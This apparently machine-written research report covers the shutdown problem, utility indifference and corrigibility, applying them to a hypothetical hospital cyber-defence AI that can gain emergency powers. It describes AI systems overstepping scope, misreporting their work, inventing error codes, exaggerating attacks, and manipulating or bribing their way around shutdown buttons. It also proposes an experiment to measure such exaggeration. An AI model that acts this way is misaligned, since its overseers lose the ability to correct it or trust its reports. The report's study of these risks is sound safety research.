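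OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the planned October release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It also fell short in telling users what work it had done, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less likely to give up on a task too early, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. Overstepping limits and misdescribing work are two of the behaviours that exaggerating an emergency would require, but the press accounts mention no case in which the model invented a reason for being allowed to overstep.

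### Reasoning towards the exception

A system could exaggerate an attack without planning to lie. Each time it was unsure whether the intruder had taken over a machine, it could find a plausible reason to count that machine, because a higher count led to the action its training favoured. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which someone has a conclusion in mind and emphasises whatever supports it.

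In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, towards a particular behaviour, such as choosing a small payoff now over a larger one later. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some outputs over others. Then they gave the model written principles that called for the opposite behaviour. They did this in five settings, one involving harmful requests. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and increasingly reinterpreted them to make its choice look compliant.

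A larger model rated how motivated the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the researchers rated 50 examples by hand, and the two scores matched exactly in 27 and were within a point in 46. Howe and Carroll also used an untrained copy of the small model as a monitor. In a growning number of cases, this monitor flagged a violation when shown only the answer but approved the same answer when also shown the reasoning. A larger monitor made this mistake in at most 2 of about 60 cases.

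A defensive system could face a similar conflict if its developer trained it hard to keep machines working and then told it to wait for approval except in a severe attack. The exception would give the system an obvious conclusion to reason toward, that the attack is severe. A duty officer who read that reasoning might judge the attack less accurately than one who saw only the list of infected machines. This is an extrapolation, because Howe and Carroll's principles contained no emergency exception and the researchers created the conflict on purpose. Their main prompt also asked for the model's preferred answer before having it consider the principles, which encourages the model to justify that answer. With a more direct prompt, motivated reasoning still usually increased, but less smoothly.

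*Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), from JPMorgan Chase's AI research group, describes agents whose instructions conflict so badly that no honest response satisfies all of them. The agents invented things such as error codes, and kept doing so once they had started. An invented error code is a false condition that excuses the agent from the conflict, but it does not give the agent more power.

### The missing experiment

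A direct test would give a model a rule with an exception, make the exception useful to the model, and measure whether the model causes or exaggerates the conditions that trigger it. A literature search found no such experiment on language models, though simpler reinforcement-learning agents have learned to exploit exceptions to rules.

The closest work measures whether models apply exceptions correctly. In 1.3% of the relevant responses in *ContextAdapt* (2026), models invoked a professional exception whose conditions were not met, and in 3.5% they missed a valid one, so if anything they were too strict. But the models only had to judge a situation, and could not change it or gain powers from it.

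Models also make plain mistakes with exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that they mishandled rules with three nested levels, where one exception cancels another. A model that wrongly declares an emergency under a complicated rule might only have misread the rule. An experiment has to distinguish such errors from responses to the incentive.

The following design is a proposal that would do this. The model runs a simulated hospital network and reports how many machines an intruder controls. The true number is three, and a few other machines show ambiguous signs. A report of ten or more counts as a severe attack. The instructions state the rule once, in plain words, and don't suggest that the model should want wider powers. Only the consequence of a severe attack changes between versions:

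| What a severe attack brings | Reports if the incentive matters | Reports if the model is only careless |
|---|---|---|
| Powers that the model needs to finish its task | Too high more often | Same error rate |
| Powers that are no help with the task | Near the baseline | Same error rate |
| No change in powers | Baseline | Same error rate |
| Loss of powers that the model needs | Too low more often | Same error rate |

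*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) similarly compares a model's answers to the same question with and without a hint that favours one answer. The version in which the model loses powers if the attack is severe is meant to identify a model that is simply alarmist. Such a model would report too many machines in every version, while a model that responded to the incentive would report fewer in this one.

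Exaggeration is the easiest behaviour to measure, but the simulation could also test for the others. In some runs the network would have no intruder, so any the model reported would be invented. In others, one infected laptop would infect more machines unless the model promptly asked to disconnect it, and the experimenters would measure how long it took to ask. They could also give the model routine tasks in which a careless choice would let an attacker in. The simulation would have to keep the records, since a model that could edit them might hide the result.

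The experiment would need roughly 350 runs of each version to reliably detect a model that overstates the attack in 5% of runs with an incentive and 1.3% without one. The 1.3% is the *ContextAdapt* error rate, used here as a stand-in. With only 20 runs, a model that exaggerated 5% of the time would have about a 36% chance of never doing so.

The experimenters would also have to check whether the model recognised that it was in a simulation, as AISI did with Astra. They could repeat the test at several stages of reinforcement learning to see whether the gap between versions grows, as motivated reasoning did in Howe and Carroll's model. If reports rose when the powers were useful and fell when a severe attack would remove them, carelessness could not explain the pattern. If the versions gave similar results after enough runs, that would be good evidence that the tested models do not respond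 to this incentive on such tasks.

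## What do the shutdown problem and utility indifference teach about a switch that a system wants pressed?

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but theorists have worked on a closely related problem since 2010. The shutdown problem is to design a useful agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, and that tries neither to prevent the press nor to cause it. Declaring an emergency is similar to pressing the button because in both cases a person's decision changes what the system does next, and the system can influence that decision beforehand.

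### Act, observe, act again

Soares and colleagues reduce the problem to three steps. The agent takes a first action, a1. It then observes whether the programmers press the button, and takes a second action, a2. The agent can predict how each first action affects the chance of a press, so it takes that effect into account when choosing a1.

The programmers start with two utility functions. UN describes the agent's normal work and may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button. US ranks shutting down above not shutting down. They have to combine the two into a single function U that meets five requirements:

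1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent the press.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It has a reason to build helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues UN.

The obvious way to combine UN and US is to use UN if nobody presses the button and US if somebody does. Suppose US awards c points for shutting down and fewer for carrying on. A system that maximized US alone would choose to shut down whatever the value of c, but c matters a great deal once the programmers combine US with UN.

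For example, suppose an agent scores 100 on its normal work and c if the programmers press the button, which they do 10% of the time if the agent does nothing to influence them. It can jam the button by giving up 2 points. Jamming guarantees a score of 98, while leaving the button alone gives an average of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × c, so the agent does better by jamming whenever c is below 80. Soares and colleagues' Theorem 1 is the general result that if the score after a press is low enough, the agent will give up some of its score to make a press less likely.

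Now suppose the agent can instead behave alarmingly, which lowers its normal score to 98 but raises the chance of a press to 60%. It then expects 0.4 × 98 + 0.6 × c, which is more than it expects from leaving the button alone whenever c is above 101.6. By Theorem 2, if the payoff after a press is high enough, the agent will give up some of its normal score to make the press more likely, and the alarming behaviour may include real harm.

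With these numbers, the agent gains nothing from either trick if c is between 80 and 101.6. This range exists only because the tricks carry a penalty. Without the penalties, both limits would be 100, and the programmers would have to set c to exactly what the agent would have scored without a press.

### The same switch with the incentive reversed

A conditional permission falls under Theorem 2. For the hospital system, the officer's declaration counts as pressing the switch, and the system's payoff afterward is too high, at 120 in a mild incident compared with 100 on a quiet day. The operators have to keep the AI from getting the switch pressed, whereas people who worry about shutdown usually imagine an AI that stops its operators from pressing its off switch.

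An off switch should be easy to reach, and it helps if many people can press it, since a mistaken press usually loses only some work. An emergency switch that gives the system more autonomy should be harder to press, because each extra person who can declare an emergency is another person the system could mislead. After the declaration, the familiar shutdown problem returns, because the system has a reason to stop the officer from ending the emergency.

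The payoffs also come from different sources. Programmers can choose c freely because US has no natural scale, but the value of a grant comes from the same goal that guides the system's ordinary work. The hospital could therefore bring 120 down to 100 only by making the powers less useful or adding an artificial correction to the system's score.

### An AI that is meant to want the press

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose creating the reversed incentive deliberately, by making an AI's own shutdown its only final goal. Users would get work out of the AI by blocking its access to the off switch until it finished a task. For example, they could lock the switch in a safe with a cryptographic code. The AI would work for access as long as it couldn't hack the safe. If it learned to hack, it would open the safe and turn itself off, so the goal also acts as a tripwire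 for a dangerous ability.

They see other advantages in the goal. Shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing. A developer could define shutdown as computing use below some threshold, and could reward an AI in training each time it pressed a shutdown button. An AI that achieves this goal also stops, whereas an AI with the goal of making at least a thousand paperclips might keep making more in case it had miscounted.

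Soares and colleagues object that an AI that wants to be shut down would manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson imagine an AI whose users want cute pictures of animals, but which produces disturbing ones in the hope that they will switch it off. They reply that this is a safe way to fail, because the AI ends up off and the users can correct its surroundings before they try again. One correction is a slow shutdown, which first cuts the AI's computing power until it is almost off and can do nothing to speed up the process. Misbehaving might then be a worse route to shutdown than doing the work.

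"Shutdown-Seeking AI" accepts that an AI could become less useful if it manipulates people into shutting it down, and calls this loss a "safety tax". Developers could avoid the loss by using shutdown-seeking systems only to test their methods and giving the systems they release other goals, but the released systems would then lack the tripwire.

Rewarding shutdown can make an AI much less useful. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which an AI has the correct reward function 90% of the time and a faulty one 10% of the time. If its designers add a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down in both cases and its expected value to people is zero. In a version where the programmers hard-code obedience to a shutdown order and the AI has no way around the button, the expected value is 0.9.

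Goldstein and Robinson's reply works much less well for a grant of autonomy. A shutdown-seeking AI that tricks its users gets turned off, but a defensive system that tricks the duty officer gains power. The tripwire also has the opposite effect, because the system best at misleading the officer can most easily obtain the wide powers. Goldstein and Robinson also point out that if a shutdown-seeking AI makes threats, people can give in and shut it down. A hospital that gave in to its defensive system would be handing over the powers it was trying to protect.

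The slow shutdown applies a little better to emergency powers. A hospital could phase in these powers so gradually that the system would gain almost nothing from manufacturing a brief incident. But the powers would also be delayed in a real attack, when speed is the main reason for having them.

### Making both outcomes worth the same

Utility indifference tries to remove any preference a system has about whether its switch is pressed. Stuart Armstrong sets out the method in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person with a finger on a detonator who will destroy the AI if it turns against humanity. The threat alone gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives or the person. If the AI valued its own destruction as highly as a successful defection, it would have no reason to complicate its plans by dealing with the explosives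 first.

The designers can't simply set the two values equal, because they would need to know how much the AI values defection. If they knew that, they could make defection worthless and wouldn't need the explosives. Armstrong's method doesn't require this knowledge.

Take an event X that may or may not happen, such as a detonation. Sort all the possible worlds in which the question arises into groups that share the same history up to that moment. Within one group, let U1 be the average utility of the worlds where X happens and U0 the average where it does not, with likelier worlds counting for more. Leave the worlds without X alone, and give each world ω in which X happens the new utility

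v(ω) = u(ω) − U1 + U0

Suppose that, for one history, the worlds with a detonation average a score of 5 and those without average 60. Every detonation world then gains 55, so both groups average 60. The AI still prefers a detonation world that scored 7 to one that scored 3, since they now score 62 and 58. Because the two averages match for every history, the chance of X makes no difference to what the AI does beforehand.

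The formula works however complicated the original utility function is. Someone with a cruder but readable version of the function can also partly check the result by testing whether the averages match. Armstrong warns that people probably couldn't sort the worlds themselves, and that leaving the sorting to the AI could be dangerous. An AI that redesigns itself might keep the correction but raise the value of defecting in worlds where X never comes up. He also recommends using a random physical event for X, and a person's decision to press a button isn't one.

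### The 2015 correction

Soares and colleagues adapt the method to a button that people press. If nobody presses it, the agent scores UN. If somebody does, the agent scores US plus a correction:

f(a1) = E[UN | no press; a1] − E[US | press; a1]

The vertical bar means "given that". The left-hand term is a bonus equal to what the agent would expect from its normal work if nobody pressed the button. The right-hand term subtracts what it expects from US after a press.

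For instance, suppose a first action leads to an average of 100 on normal work without a press and an average of 20 on US with one. The correction is 80, so the agent also averages 100 after a press. If the chance of a press is p, its overall expectation is

(1 − p) × 100 + p × 100 = 100

The result no longer depends on p, the chance of a press. Jamming the button or alarming the programmers would change p but not the 100, so the agent will not give up even a tiny part of its normal score to make a press more or less likely.

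A fixed bonus of 80 would not keep the agent indifferent for long. If the agent won a lottery and could now expect 150 from its normal work, it would want to guard the button, whereas if a setback left it expecting only 70, it would want somebody to press it. The bonus therefore has to change as the agent's prospects change.

The agent still obeys after a press, because by the time it chooses its second action, the first is over and f is a fixed amount, so only US affects the choice. But the correction also makes the agent choose its first action exactly as if it were certain that nobody would press the button, since both cases are worth E[UN | no press; a1].

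### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues use a coin toss to show how this can go wrong. The agent's normal utility is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can simply watch, which is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

It can also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays up only when the coin lands heads. The average of UN given no press is therefore

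1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

The agent builds the arm, and would give up as many as 5 points to do so. The arm ensures that every tails comes with a press, but it doesn't affect the coin, which still lands tails half the time. After a press, the correction gives the agent the score it would have expected without one. That score is 10, because the arm has removed tails from the cases without a press.

Here, an agent manages the news when it arranges for an event to follow bad outcomes so that its calculation leaves those outcomes out. The phrase comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who criticised evidential decision theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". That theory favours an action if learning that one had taken it would be good news, even if the action does nothing to cause the good result.

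An agent that can't reach its own button could commit to doing something destructive whenever its luck is bad, so that the programmers press the button for it. It could also prevent a press when its luck is good. If an arm already pressed the button whenever the coin landed heads, the cases without a press would all be tails, worth 0, and removing the arm would raise the agent's expectation to 5. So the correction gives the agent reasons both to cause and to prevent a press, even though it will never give up utility just to change the overall chance of one.

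This problem doesn't show up in a single average. If a designer checked only whether the agent scored the same with and without a press, the answer would be yes whether or not the agent had built the arm.

### Why the agent neglects its successors

The correction also fails the fourth requirement. Soares and colleagues describe an agent about to write software to run heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines halt safely if somebody presses the shutdown button, but this takes slightly more effort.

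Suppose the careless version leaves the agent with 100 points of normal utility and the careful version with 99.9. If somebody presses the button, US gives −1,000 if the machines keep running and 0 if they stop. The correction for the careless version is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, so after a press the agent scores −1,000 + 1,100 = 100. The correction for the careful version is 99.9, so the agent scores 99.9. The agent therefore writes the careless version, because it scores 0.1 points higher.

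Raising the penalty to a million would make no difference, because the correction fully offsets it. The agent is designed to make its early choices as if nobody will press the button, so it has no use for machines that respond to the button. Soares and colleagues considered this problem harder to fix than managing the news, because the offset is central to how the method works. They also could not settle how much of its resources an agent should devote to staying obedient. An agent that had to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

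Carey found that under a cruder form of indifference, a small difference in reward can decide whether an AI allows shutdown. In his game, the AI's reward for shutting down equals the reward it would expect once it had reached the point where the button works, but it can take a detour that avoids that point. A faulty AI lets people shut it down if the detour slightly lowers its expected reward, but avoids shutdown if the detour slightly raises it, perhaps because the AI can put the button's hardware to another use. Keeping the AI exactly indifferent at every moment would often leave its choice undefined. If it broke ties by deferring to a person, it would defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, which would leave it very little autonomy.

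### The causal repair

Soares and colleagues suggested that a different kind of "if" might stop an agent from managing the news. Conditioning on no press means considering only the cases in which nobody presses the button. Once the agent has built its arm, those are exactly the cases in which the coin lands heads. An intervention, written do(no press), means imagining that something outside the situation holds the button up while everything that happened earlier stays the same. The coin still lands tails half the time, so

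E[UN | do(no press); arm] = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

The arm is now worth no more than watching, and an agent that had to spend anything on it would leave it unbuilt.

Forum discussion of the 2015 paper soon produced a version of this repair. The agent gets the score for what happened plus the score it would have expected if an outside force had set the button the other way:

- without a press, UN + E[US | do(press)]
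- with a press, US + E[UN | do(no press)]

The calculation must use the coin's actual result. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the agent gets 0 from the UN term, just as it would have without the arm.

In a later forum post, *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016), Jessica Taylor replaces the imagined intervention with a hidden mechanism controlled by a three-sided die, which is rolled before the button comes into use. On one very rare result, the mechanism holds the button up whatever anyone does. On another, equally rare, it pushes the button down. Otherwise it does nothing. The agent can see the button but not the die.

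The agent's utility counts only two rare cases. It scores the agent on its normal goal when the mechanism holds the button up and on its shutdown goal when the mechanism pushes the button down. Guarding or pressing the button makes no difference in these cases, so the agent has no reason to do either. When the button goes down on an ordinary day, the agent can't rule out that the mechanism pushed it. That is the only explanation that affects its score, so it shuts down.

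This version also gives the agent a reason to prepare for a press. With equal weights on the two goals, the careless machinery software is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450, while the careful version is worth 0.5 × 99.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 49.95. The agent now writes the careful version because nothing offsets the −1,000 penalty.

Taylor still considers the repair a failure, for two reasons. The first is that the agent makes bad bets. In the cases it cares about, the button's position has nothing to do with whether a person tried to press it. It would therefore treat the button staying up after a hard push as roughly an even chance, although this almost never happens, and anyone with ordinary beliefs could win money by betting against it.

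The other reason is more dangerous. Suppose people's backup for a stuck button is to bomb the AI. The normal half of the agent's utility comes only from cases where the button cannot go down, and in some of those cases people have tried to press it. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the attack that would follow, perhaps by manipulating people, even though it has no reason to interfere with the button. Taylor attributes both problems to the agent ignoring nearly everything that is likely to happen.

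### A robot that hands out its own permissions

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies similar ideas to an example much closer to a conditional permission. A robot at the door of a concert gives wristbands to guests it judges old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it gains a point for serving somebody with a wristband and loses one for serving somebody without. The wristband is supposed to show that a guest is an adult, but the robot itself decides who gets one.

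Half of the guests are adults, and two-thirds of all guests look their age. A human checks one guest in a hundred, corrects any mistake and deducts a point for it. The robot also loses a point if it asks for identification. If it gives wristbands only to guests who look like adults, its expected score is about 0.50 points per guest. If it gives them to everybody, its expected score is 0.99. So it gives everybody a wristband and later serves drinks to the teenagers.

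Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event riggable if the agent can change its probability. In symbols, an event X is unriggable if

E[X | h; π] = E[X | h; π′]

for every history h and every pair of policies π and π′, where a policy is a complete plan of action. Wearing a wristband is riggable. Being an adult is not, at least not by the robot.

One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's solutions, which they call a policy counterfactual, makes the robot's bar reward depend on whether the guest would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. The robot can't change this by handing out wristbands, because it depends only on the guest's age. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults. The weakness of this solution is that people lose control over the actual event. If a manager gave somebody a wristband by hand, the robot's reward would still depend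 on the hypothetical check.

The causal counterfactual is designed to keep that control. It bases the bar reward only on guests whom a human has checked, adding a point for serving an adult and subtracting one for serving a teenager. The human has already corrected those guests' wristbands, so the robot's earlier decision makes no difference to them. The robot doesn't know which guests were checked, except when a penalty reveals it. It can never rule out a check, so it treats every guest as if the reward might count.

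This works like Taylor's hidden mechanism, with a real 1% inspection in place of the die. In general, the substitute event must be no more likely than the original event would be if the agent did all it could to prevent it. If the original event is certain whatever the agent does, the agent pursues the goal attached to that event, as its designers intended.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also generalise the correction from the shutdown model to an agent that changes goals at a set time. Just after the change, the agent receives the best score it could have expected from the old goal, minus what it expects from the new one. If the robot changed from its door goal to its bar goal in this way, the correction would cancel any gain from the extra wristbands. But the agent has no incentive to keep the correction, because it would expect neither to gain nor to lose by deleting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke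 therefore suggest a small change to the formula to make it more stable.

### Has this solved the narrow problem?

Researchers still disagree about how much the repair achieves. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, part of the online resources for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, runs into messy obstacles even in toy models and would probably face worse ones in the real world. Raemon (2025), in *Why Corrigibility is Hard, and Important*, reposted this argument on the forum LessWrong, along with a passage about shutdown buttons.

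Some readers disagreed. One reply was that utility indifference, with a known adjustment to stop the agent from managing the news, fully solves the narrow problem of switching an agent from one goal to another without giving it a reason to control the switch. Another was that the 2015 paper considers only agents that maximise expected utility, so the failures it describes are weak evidence about other designs. Soares and colleagues had also said that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation. Koen Holtman has since developed another version of indifference, and Elliott Thornley has developed a design that does not assume an agent can rank every pair of outcomes.

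The narrow claim seems right within the model. If the agent calculates its compensation by intervention and keeps past events fixed, it gains nothing from the arm or from a change in the chance of a press. But the claim leaves out the fourth requirement. An agent that is fully compensated for a switch won't spend even a minute preparing for it. Taylor's version does prepare, but it also makes bad bets and has a reason to disable the backup. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many of the five requirements a solution has to meet.

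For a conditional permission, the narrow problem matters more, because the main worry is that the system wants the switch pressed. A separate question is whether the correction still works when the event is a real attack instead of a button press. Taylor's objection about the backup would matter there too, since a hospital needs a way to stop the system if the officer's declaration was a mistake.

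### When indifference leads to obedience

Carey and Everitt ask what else has to be true for an indifferent agent to be under human control, and they define three properties. An agent is obedient if it would completely shut down itself and its helpers whenever the person asked. The person is vigilant if they ask for shutdown whenever, given what they know, it would be better than letting the agent continue. An agent is cautious if shutting it down would leave the person no worse off, on average, than a neutral starting point. Without caution, an agent could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant person would never switch it off.

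An agent that has the first and third properties and keeps the person vigilant is certain to be beneficial, in the sense that the person's expected utility is at least neutral. Indifference can produce such an agent if the penalty for ignoring a shutdown request is large enough and several other conditions hold:

| What has to be true | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| The person stays vigilant | After any first action that best serves the normal goal if no request comes | Under every plan the method might choose |
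| Obedience is possible | After any such first action | Under at least one plan |
| Both answers from the person are possible | Under every plan | Not needed |
| Shutting down is harmless on average | Under every plan | Under every plan the method might choose |
| Result | The agent obeys the requests that actually arise | The agent would obey any request |

The causal repair helps most in the second row. Utility indifference requires that the agent can still obey no matter how carelessly it acted beforehand, a condition the building site does not meet. Causal indifference requires only that at least one plan preserves obedience, because it gives the agent a reason to choose that plan.

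Neither method ensures the first row. Carey and Everitt give an example in which a person would prefer the AI to shut down half the time. Manipulating the person raises the AI's normal reward and can stop the person from asking for a shutdown they would have wanted. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the person and then obey whatever the person says. The result is worth −0.25 to the person on average, compared with 0 if the AI had shut down.

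Neither agent is trying to influence the request. Each benefits from the manipulation for another reason, and the lost request is a side effect. Similarly, a hospital system that was completely indifferent to whether the officer declared an emergency could still mislead her into declaring one, if a vague or alarming report took less effort to write than an accurate one.

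## Can a system be made indifferent to whether the emergency condition holds?

A hospital could apply the correction from the shutdown model to the emergency itself or only to the permission that follows it. The choice matters because a defensive system is supposed to care about emergencies. The two designs below are this report's own analysis and use the invented scores for the hospital system. Those scores value a quiet day under ordinary limits at 100, and a severe emergency at 40 under ordinary limits and 80 with the permission.

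### Indifference to the emergency

An emergency-indifferent system expects 100 points whether or not an emergency happens. With the permission, the system would otherwise expect 80 points in a severe emergency and 120 in a mild incident, so the hospital adds 20 points in the severe emergency and subtracts 20 in the mild incident. The system then gains nothing by opening the firewall to a ransomware gang.

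But it also gains nothing by keeping the gang out. Suppose an urgent update costs the system 1 point of effort and cuts the chance of a severe emergency from 10% to 1%. Without the correction, the system compares

- skipping the update: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98
- installing it: 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 80 − 1 = 98.8

and installs it. With the correction, skipping the update is worth 100 and installing it is worth 99, so the system skips it.

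As in the shutdown model, the correction would be fixed once an attack had begun, so the system would still fight the attack. But if the hospital corrected mild and severe incidents separately, the system would have no reason to stop a mild incident from becoming severe. It would leave the infected pharmacy laptop connected if that saved any effort. A defensive system can therefore be made indifferent to the emergency condition in theory, but doing so defeats the purpose of having the system.

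### Indifference to the grant

A grant-indifferent system still cares whether there is an attack, but not whether it receives wider powers during one. The hospital subtracts the value of the permission separately in each situation:

| Situation | Ordinary limits | Permission, uncorrected | Correction | Permission, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emergency | 100 | 130 | −30 | 100 |
| Mild incident | 85 | 120 | −35 | 85 |
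| Severe emergency | 40 | 80 | −40 | 40 |

Causing a mild incident now lowers the system's score by 15 points, and causing a severe emergency lowers it by 60, even if the officer is certain to declare an emergency. Inventing or exaggerating an attack doesn't raise its score, so even a small penalty is enough to deter lying. The correction also gives the system a stronger reason to prevent attacks. Installing the urgent update now raises its expected score by 4.4 points, from 94 to 98.4, instead of by 0.8.

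The correction doesn't change how the system uses its powers once it has them. Suppose that in a severe emergency it can disable the attackers' server, for a score of 80, or only isolate wards faster, for a score of 65. Subtracting 40 from both leaves 40 and 25, a gap of 15 points as before, so the system still disables the server. This works only if the hospital fixes the correction when it grants the powers. If the hospital recalculated the correction afterwards to bring the actual result back to 40, both choices would score 40 and the system would have no reason to use its powers well.

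The hospital also has to compare the same attack with and without the permission. If its baseline were the average of all days without the permission, the system could raise that average by arranging for the permission to be granted on bad days, which is the problem of managing the news.

A correction made when the powers are granted does not remove the system's incentive to keep them. If keeping the powers for another night is worth 10 points, the system has a reason to persuade the officer that the attack is still going on. The hospital would need to add 10 points when she ends the declaration, so that the system loses nothing by returning to its ordinary limits.

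An error in the correction can encourage some kinds of misconduct but not others. If the hospital subtracts 25 points for a mild incident instead of 35, the grant is still worth 10 points to the system. Causing the incident would lower the system's score from 100 to 95, but exaggerating an existing incident would raise it by 10. If the hospital subtracts too much, the system has a reason to hide a real attack.

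### The alarms and tools that nobody would prepare

Indifference to the grant removes good reasons for wanting it as well as bad ones. Suppose a severe attack is under way and the system must spend 1 point of effort gathering evidence for the duty officer. Without the correction, a successful alarm raises its score from 40 to 79. With the correction, the alarm lowers its score from 40 to 39, so the system stays silent. The hospitals lose 40 points' worth of protection, because the correction changes only the system's score, not the damage from the attack.

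The same happens with tools that are useful only under the permission, such as a tested procedure for disabling foreign servers. Suppose preparing the procedure takes 1 point of effort and raises the value of a severe emergency with the permission from 80 to 95. The correction then grows from 40 to 55, which cancels the benefit and leaves the system 1 point worse off. If the hospital froze the correction at 40, the system would score 55 with the permission and the procedure ready. It would then have an incentive to prepare, but also a 15-point incentive to obtain the permission.

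People can probably supply the tools. Hospital staff can write and test the procedure before an emergency and store it where the system will find it once one is declared, much as Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready before an incident. This works best for kinds of attack that somebody has anticipated.

Providing the alarm is harder because it has to come quickly. A separate detector could watch the network and call the officer, but it might miss an intruder that only the defensive system has the access to see. The hospital could also require a report in the same format every hour, so that reporting an attack took no more effort than reporting that nothing had happened. The system would then have no reason to stay silent about an attack, but the requirement wouldn't give it a reason to report accurately.

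### A simulated car factory

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) tests a correction of this kind on a simulated agent that runs a car factory. At each step, the agent builds ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. People in the simulation turn against petrol cars and press a button at the end of step 6. Each petrol car adds 2 points to the agent's score before the press and subtracts 2 afterwards, while each electric car always adds 1. The agent can also build only nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

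Without a correction, the agent lobbied to delay the button press, and with enough lobbying power it prevented the press for the whole run. When Holtman raised the reward for an electric car after the press to 2.5 points, the agent lobbied for an earlier press instead. This is closer to the case of a defensive system that has an incentive to get an emergency declared. Only a reward of exactly 2 points removed both incentives.

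Holtman's correction calculates the right balance when the button is pressed, and works like Armstrong and O'Rourke's correction for an agent that changes goals. The corrected agent did not lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power shown, and the button was pressed after step 6 as planned. Holtman also proves that the correction leaves later choices unchanged. Applying only 90% of the correction brought back a weak incentive to lobby, as subtracting too little would in the hospital example.

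#### Reasons that the correction leaves in place

The correction removes only the incentive that comes from switching goals. In another simulation, Holtman let the agent press or disable the button itself and varied how this affected car production during that step. The agent left the button alone when interfering reduced production by 1%, but pressed or disabled it when interfering increased production by 1%. The correction didn't cancel this incentive because it came from the original goal.

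An alarm at the hospital can have similar side benefits. Even if the officer rejects it, she may send a technician to do overdue updates, and the board may respond to a year of frequent alarms by buying the system more computing power. If the technician's visit is worth 2 points, a false alarm on a quiet day scores 102, even though the grant itself is worth nothing to the system.

Holtman proposes making interference use up resources that the agent would rather spend on its task. The hospital could apply this by deducting 3 points from the system for every alarm, but that would also discourage true alarms. A better option is to send the technician on a fixed schedule, so that an alarm doesn't bring extra help. The hospital would still have to find every other way the system benefits from raising alarms, including benefits that appear only after months.

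#### Preparing for the switch

Holtman's agent also neglected tools that it would need only after the button press. In one run, a process would destroy the agent's ability to build electric cars at step 10 unless the agent gave up one car at step 3. The corrected agent did not give up the car, and it built nothing from step 10 onwards.

Holtman fixed this with a penalty of 10,000 points whenever the agent's prospects under the new goal fell below a set minimum. The agent then spent resources on the protection. Because the penalty doesn't depend on when anyone presses the button, it gives the agent no extra reason to lobby. A hospital could similarly penalise its system on any day when no working emergency procedure exists, whether or not an attack happens. This would secure only a minimum level of preparation, and someone would have to define and test that minimum.

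The simulations partly answer Armstrong and O'Rourke's worry that an agent has no incentive to keep its correction. Holtman's agent judges any future version of itself by its current goal, and a version without the correction would waste production on lobbying, so the agent normally keeps it. But it can be bribed. It refused a simulated character's offer of four new petrol cars for deleting the correction, but accepted six. With a 10,000-point penalty for changing its goal, it took an offer of just over 5,000 cars to persuade it. Holtman warns that a penalty this large can also make the agent devote a lot of resources to protecting its goal, or give in to anyone who threatens to change it.

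### Agents without a preference about the switch

In a 2024 paper, Elliott Thornley asked how much of the shutdown problem remains if an agent doesn't necessarily maximise expected utility. His model agent can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out his first theorem as resting on six conditions. For example, the agent has consistent preferences, prefers a higher chance of a better result, plans by predicting its own later choices, and doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the effects.

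Under these conditions, Thornley reaches much the same result as Soares and colleagues. An agent tries to cause or prevent the shutdown button being pressed, depending on whether it prefers the outcome it expects with the press or without it.

Thorstad objects to the condition about tampering, using the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI that cares about people's wishes may want to keep running and still not resist a request to stop. The request is also evidence that continuing may be harmful. Such evidence is less useful in the hospital, where the officer's declaration is based mostly on the system's own severity score. If the system has inflated that score, it learns nothing new about the attack from the declaration.

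A more patient agent has a stronger incentive to control the button. Suppose that controlling it would earn the agent 1 extra point every day from tomorrow, forever. If the agent values each day half as much as the day before, the extra points are worth 1 point today. If it values each day at 99% of the day before, they are worth 99 points today, and the agent would give up almost that much to control the button. A hospital could weaken the incentive by making its system less patient, but the system would then also neglect updates that prevent attacks next month.

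It is hard to give an agent ordinary preferences without making it care whether the button is pressed. Suppose an agent prefers a long run that earns $2 to a long run that earns $1. If it is exactly indifferent between a short run and the $1 long run, it must prefer the $2 long run to the short one.

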